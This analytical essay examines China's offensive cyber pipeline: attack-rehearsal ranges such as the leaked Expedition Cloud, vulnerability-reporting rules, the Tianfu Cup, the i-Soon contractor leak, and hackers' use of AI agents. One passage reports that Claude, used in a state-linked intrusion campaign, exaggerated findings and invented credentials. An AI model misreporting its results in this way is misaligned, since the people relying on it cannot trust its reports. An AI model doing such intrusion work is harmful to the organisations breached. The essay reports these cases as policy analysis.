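Cary's reports named the company two or three years before the sanctions, but they didn't reveal that it ran a botnet, and no public evidence shows that its ranges contributed to one. Cary and Benincasa think its range business "likely" made its operations more effective but say the extent is unclear. Selling range training is also a poor warning sign by itself, since the LABScon talk on Chinese ranges identified 120 firms offering ranges or live exercises, and the US had indicted or sanctioned three of them. More firms surely do secret work, but we can't tell which from their product lists.

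There is much more direct evidence about CyberPeace, the other main supplier. In 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* described source code and design files for a range called Expedition Cloud. The files had come from a developer's infected computer and ended up on an unsecured server. The platform copies the "real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina, including power and transport networks. One team maps the copied network and another attacks it, while the platform records everything they do so that analysts can replay the operation.

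Cary told The Record that foreign analysts had never before seen Chinese documents explicitly describe targeting foreign networks. "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built," he said. He immediately thought of Li's 2018 paper. He explained that hackers who had practised on a copy of a network could move much faster when they returned to the real one.

*Critical strike*, the NetAskari blog post that broke the story, names the Ministry of Public Security as the client, based on a staff contact list and an old link to a provincial police domain. The Record, however, reports that the documents do not identify the buyer, and its experts thought there could be several. The two outlets also give different impressions of the platform's purpose. The Record found no specified role for defenders, whereas NetAskari describes a design diagram that lists contests between attacking and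 defending teams. The files show what CyberPeace designed but do not record an attack on a real power grid.

Even so, the leak is the best support yet for *Downrange*. The design dates from around 2021, so a Chinese company was already building a range for rehearsing attacks when Cary warned that ranges "could allow" this in the future.

### Cary's forecast about AI

Cary's main writing on AI dates from 2020 to 2022, before language models could do much hacking. According to CSET's introduction, his 2021 report on universities judges that AI "almost certainly will not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace". It also says that applying machine learning to cyber operations "may prove to be transformative".

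The two statements are compatible if the first is about rivalry between states and the second is about the daily work of hackers. China and the US could keep spying on the same targets for the same reasons, with much better tools. But the same introduction says machine learning could be a "game-changing technology" in the competition between nations, which is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly".

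The forecast about operations has held up well, since hackers linked to China now use AI agents on real targets. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Further cases followed in the autumn of 2026:

- Google found that some hackers had gone beyond chatbot prompts to systems that carry out large parts of an intrusion, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026).
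- Chinese-linked hackers used AI agents in an attack on a cloud supply chain, SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in October.
- A group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked several high-value targets with an AI-driven tool, ARTEX, and two commercial language models, one of them DeepSeek. The case is in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).
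- Attackers used Cairn, a free framework for AI agents, to breach semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), from the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, linked the attackers to China.

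Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, but several companies have found the same thing independently, and they name particular tools. Investigators could sometimes identify both the framework and the model, which counts against the 2021 view of Recorded Future's technology chief that AI would be almost impossible to spot in an attack. However, we don't hear about the cases investigators missed. Lee (2026) nonetheless argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

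Whether AI has changed the competition itself is more disputed. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) presents experts who think established security controls can largely contain AI agents. This may well be true for organisations that apply those controls carefully, but many don't. Agents that carry out large parts of an intrusion could also let the same hackers attack many more targets. Cary's "almost certainly" was too confident, even if the balance between China and the US doesn't change much.

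### Do AI agents replace trained hackers?

If AI agents can do the hacking, China may need fewer of the people its contests and ranges produce, or each of those people could do much more. In 2021, Cary leaned towards the second view. He wrote that automated tools still needed specialists to run them and fix their errors, and one Chinese contest already paired two people with a machine.

Anthropic's case fits that view fairly well. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If people's attention were the only limit, a team could run five to ten times as many operations as before. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials, so someone competent had to check its results.

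Trained people are probably becoming less scarce for less demanding work. Cairn is free, so a group can get a capable agent without employing anyone who could have built it. Running one doesn't require a degree that combines AI and security, either. In his study of AI courses, Cary expected graduates with both skills to speed up the adoption of AI tools, but having both matters less when the tools take instructions in plain language. People who can improve the agents, judge their results and handle targets the agents fail to breach remain scarce. The best contest players are good candidates for that work.

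Ranges may also gain value as a source of training data for AI. The designers of Expedition Cloud valued the recordings of each exercise above the skills the operators gained. Cary told The Record that the end goal was "to facilitate the automation of offensive campaigns". Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range that NATO uses for exercises, thought such recordings could train an AI to find attack routes much faster than a person. The leaked files don't show that anyone has done this yet. If it works, a skilled hacker's practice sessions could help train many AI agents, and China would have good reason to keep holding exercises even if it needed fewer hackers.

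## How software flaws reach state hackers and their contractors

Trained hackers still need flaws they can exploit in their targets' software. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have given the state a way to collect them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where reports of these flaws go.

### From a software maker to the intelligence service

A company that learns of a flaw in a product it sells in China has two days to report it on the industry ministry's platform. Cary explained in an interview with The Record, *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, that the form asks how to trigger the flaw and lets people upload code that demonstrates it.

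The ministry must share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC has its own vulnerability database and shares its data with partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the military contractor Beijing Topsec and a Shanghai Jiao Tong centre that researches "APT attack and defense". Cary told The Record it was as if the US made companies report flaws to its civilian cybersecurity agency, then told the CIA and NSA to become that agency's partners.

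Cary and Del Rosso couldn't see how quickly the ministry forwards reports to the partners or how much detail each partner gets, because the platform admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number. Speed matters because a flaw loses much of its value once the maker patches it. The two cite Mandiant's finding that patches took just nine days in 2018 and 2019. A company that took the full two days allowed for reporting a flaw would leave hackers about a week to obtain the report and build an exploit.

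Cary and Del Rosso use the nine-day figure to argue that collecting such reports would give the US government little defensive benefit. The short period also limits attackers, but less so, because a spy needs only one vulnerable target and many organisations install patches late. They also acknowledge that the Chinese system may help defenders, since security companies with early access to reports could learn to detect an attack before a patch exists.

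### Who has to report

In 2022 Cary told the US-China commission that the duty applied to "any individual or company doing business in China". Duan and Xie (2021) explain in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* that the rules are narrower.

| Who | Main duties | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of hardware and software | Fix flaws; report them to the industry ministry within two days; tell the makers of affected components | Reward people who report flaws |
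| Network operators | Verify and repair flaws in their systems | |
| People who find, collect or publish flaws | Publish nothing before a fix without clearance; give unpublished details to nobody abroad except the product's maker | |
| Other organisations and individuals | Do not exploit flaws or illegally sell them | Report flaws to the maker and to government databases, including the MSS's |

A researcher in China can still report a flaw directly to Apple or Microsoft, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Bloomberg in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The state learns of the flaw if the researcher volunteers it or the company reports it. Cary also testified that hackers could collect flaws before the companies knew about them. The two-day rule doesn't make this possible, because a company's two days to report a flaw start only when it learns of the flaw.

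By 2023, Cary and Del Rosso were writing that independent researchers were "not expressly required" to report to the ministry. But they suggest the opposite in a footnote, and Cary included researchers again when he spoke to The Record. Lawyers also differ on who must report. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, apply the duty to report within two days to network operators as well, but that still wouldn't cover someone working alone.

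The footnote's evidence is the Log4j case. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In 2021 an Alibaba employee reported a severe flaw in it to Apache, the foundation that maintains it, apparently without telling the government first. Cary testified that Alibaba seemed to have lost a government contract as a result, while the news report he later cited described regulators suspending a partnership.

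Alibaba is a software supplier, so if its own products contained Log4j, as seems likely, it had to tell both Apache and the ministry. Its punishment therefore doesn't show that individuals have to report flaws. But it may still have changed what researchers do, and Cary expected them to hesitate before bypassing the government again.

Foreign companies are probably the biggest gap in the system. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful that were reporting flaws in their own products. Cary told The Record that in one case a local branch had decided to comply. But he said he would be "astounded" if Microsoft were taking part without some kind of workaround. If he is right, the ministry may be missing many of the flaws spies want most, those in products that foreign governments use.

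### Do hackers use the reports?

Cary and Del Rosso don't trace any flaw from the new platform to an attack. They cite a 2022 Microsoft report that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, which Microsoft called a "likely" result of the rules. They caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend, but in their conclusion they treat the increase as a sign that hackers are using the vulnerability reports.

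The evidence is better for the MSS's own, older database. In 2017 Recorded Future found that the ministry was delaying publication of severe flaws, probably so that its hackers could use them. Companies that partner with the database must supply it with flaws, and their number grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Top-tier partners must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical.

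Cary and Del Rosso add up these minimums to estimate that the partners employ at least 1,190 researchers and give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, assuming every company meets its quota and no two submit the same flaw. The true number of flaws could easily be higher, because the quota is only about 1.6 per researcher per year, which is undemanding for a professional. Since these flaws go straight to the MSS, the partnerships may matter more to its hackers than the 2021 rules do.

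The rules did coincide with a loss of public information. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry isn't passing reports on to the manufacturers. One foreign company told them that it filed reports but received none about its own products in return, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. However, the drop in published flaws could have other causes, and it doesn't show that hackers have the missing ones. The rules forbid publishing most flaws before a patch is available, and industrial equipment is slow to patch. Researchers may also have lost interest in a voluntary database once a compulsory one existed.

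Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of programmes that pay for bug reports, worried most that other countries would copy the requirement. She argued in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that a government database of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Cary and Del Rosso also oppose copying the requirement. They would rather speed up the public system that verifies flaws and gives them identification numbers, so that all defenders learn of them sooner, though they accept that this might briefly increase attacks.

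### The bug payments

Cary gave the commission data from a large American platform that passes flaws from researchers to companies and pays the researchers. US companies spent $44 million through it in 2021. Researchers in the US received $6.7 million (15%), those in China $4.2 million (10%) and those in India $4.1 million (9%). Russia and Britain followed with about $2 million each.

Cary concludes that China's talent pool rivals those of the other four countries. That is fair for totals, but China has over four times as many people as the US. Researchers in the Netherlands earned $1.2 million, more than 20 times as much per inhabitant as those in China. Data from one year on one platform may also miss many of the best Chinese researchers, who can sell directly to Apple or Microsoft.

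He also claimed that the policy "effectively bought at least $4m worth of research for free". The "at least" isn't justified, because the true value could be well above or below $4 million. The rules were in force for only the last four months of 2021, so if payments were spread evenly over the year, only about $1.4 million of the research fell under them. The state would have received those flaws only if the researchers volunteered them or the affected companies reported them, and a flaw in one company's website may be useless for espionage. On the other hand, as Cary notes, some flaws would fetch far more on the black market.

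A researcher in China who sends unpublished details of a flaw to a platform like this one may be breaking the rules, because the platform is not the product's maker. Moussouris told The Record that platforms that wanted to keep their Chinese researchers might have to give the ministry their reports, including those about non-Chinese companies.

### The Tianfu Cup

China had begun keeping its researchers' discoveries in the country before 2021. Pwn2Own, an international contest founded in 2007, pays hackers to break into popular products and reports the flaws to the makers. In 2016 it introduced a top title, which Chinese teams won every time until they stopped competing, according to an organiser quoted by Insurance Journal. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, argued that flaws found by Chinese experts should stay in China. The government then barred researchers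 from contests abroad, and no Chinese team competed in Pwn2Own in 2018.

The Tianfu Cup replaced it that November, with more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants attacked similar products, but a 2018 regulation required them to report the flaws they found to the government first. Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 won the $200,000 top prize with an exploit that took control of fully updated iPhones, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. Two months later Google and Apple found the hack in use against Uyghurs, according to The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy on the Uyghurs*. Someone at the contest or at Zhao's company probably passed it on, although the timing doesn't show who.

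In a leaked chat, employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon mentioned a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the leaked chats, told Bloomberg that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) reproduces a chat in which i-Soon's chief executive discusses whether the company could get the exploits. So i-Soon's staff apparently believed that the police had the exploits, but the company still had to ask for them even though it worked for the police.

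The contest has since become more secretive. After a two-year break it returned in January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security, with no public results, according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. The targets included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11, but the prize pool was about $140,000, less than Zhao won for one exploit in 2018. The ministry may be getting exploits cheaply, or the best researchers may be keeping their best work for other buyers. The second possibility would hurt China if, as Benincasa argues in War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*, it relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical flaws.

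### i-Soon and its competitors

The chats come from internal i-Soon files that someone posted online in February 2024. Cary co-wrote an early analysis, SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, when it was still unclear whether the files were genuine. Unit 42 soon judged with high confidence that they were.

i-Soon's clients included the Ministry of Public Security, the MSS and the PLA. It competed for small contracts from many government agencies and advertised its past hacking to win them. In a bid for work in Xinjiang, for example, it boasted of having hacked counterterrorism centres in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and less for data from other ministries.

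i-Soon's employees complained about low pay, gambled on mahjong in the office and hoped for jobs at better companies. One of them hacked a university that wasn't on the target list, and a supervisor dismissed the hack as an accident. Even so, the company appears to have broken into at least 14 governments and NATO.

China's hacking industry looks more like a competitive market than a smoothly run state system. Government demand drives it, but officials don't plan every operation. HarfangLab, a French security company, found that contractors like i-Soon may break into a target first and hope a client will want the data. SentinelOne concluded that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones.

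In March 2025, US prosecutors charged several i-Soon employees, along with Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, two men linked to Hafnium. The US Treasury had sanctioned Yin that January over a break-in to its own systems. If the allegations are true, even a hacker this skilled sold his work through middlemen. Zhou allegedly sold it through i-Soon, whose executives considered merging with Zhou's company but scolded him for being a mere broker, according to SentinelLABS.

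i-Soon was near the bottom of the market, however. Cary's July 2025 study for SentinelLABS ranks Chengdu 404, a steadier company that competed with i-Soon and also gave it work, one step higher. The contractors closest to the state include Shanghai Firetech, the Hafnium-linked company whose patent filings he studied. It took specific tasks from the Shanghai office of the MSS. Its tools for home appliances could help agents spy on a person at close range. Cary thinks other MSS offices may have bought its tools, which would explain why nobody has seen Hafnium use some of them, but he found no contracts.

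Hafnium's most famous operation, the Microsoft Exchange attacks, began eight months before the rules took effect, which suggests that contractors this close to the state may not depend on compulsory reports. The month the attacks began, Orange Tsai, a researcher in Taiwan, announced that he had found a powerful flaw, which turned out to be one of those Hafnium was using. SentinelLABS raises the possibility that the Shanghai office stole his research, or got it from an insider at Microsoft, and gave it to its contractors. Hafnium could also have found the flaws independently.

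### How the American supply compares

The US also keeps flaws secret for its own hackers. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released exploits allegedly stolen from the NSA. But the US government relies on finding or buying flaws, and Bernsen argued in a 2025 Atlantic Council report that it buys them badly. Uren (2025) summarises her case in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*. The government favours large contractors and extremely reliable exploits, so it gets excellent products at very high prices from few suppliers. New graduates also need at least another year of training before they can produce an exploit worth selling. China, in contrast, has a "comprehensive and deliberate feeder system" of universities, conferences and contests.

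Uren finds the American half of the report excellent but the Chinese half less insightful, because it mostly describes what Americans think about China. The i-Soon files support his caution. China may well have more software flaws and people to draw on, but it also has brokers, bored employees and contractors who can't get the exploits they want.

### When AI finds flaws in bulk

Zhou Hongyi, who wanted flaws to stay in China, also called software that automatically finds and exploits them an "assassin's mace", a weapon that can offset a stronger opponent's advantages. AI systems can now find flaws in real software cheaply, as DARPA's 2025 final showed. Yin and colleagues say the 2021 rules still apply, so a company that scans its own products with AI could have to send the ministry hundreds of reports within two days.

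Fixing flaws would take much longer than reporting them. If a scan found 500 flaws and the company fixed 20 a week, fixing them all would take 25 weeks, and the ministry would have the full list for nearly all of that time. Foreign companies that comply would be especially exposed, so they would have a stronger reason to look for the kind of workaround Cary suspects at Microsoft.

In January 2026 China also raised the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators that break its cybersecurity law from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). If higher fines make companies more cautious, some may report every alarm their scanners raise, including false ones. The ministry has partly prepared for this. Cary and Del Rosso found that in 2019 a state institute that now helps oversee the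 ministry's platform hired a company to design a way to check and score flaws automatically.

But each report would be worth less. State hackers with good AI tools could find many of the same flaws themselves, and so could researchers elsewhere, who would get them fixed. A company with a good scanner could easily meet the MSS's quota of 35 flaws a year. The reports might then be most useful as a warning. A hacking team that saw a flaw it had kept secret appear in the ministry's database would know that the software's maker had found it and that the exploit would soon stop working.

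A bigger database would also be a more valuable target for foreign spies, as Moussouris warned. Chinese companies are the least able to avoid reporting, so unpatched flaws in China's own software would probably make up much of what an intruder found.
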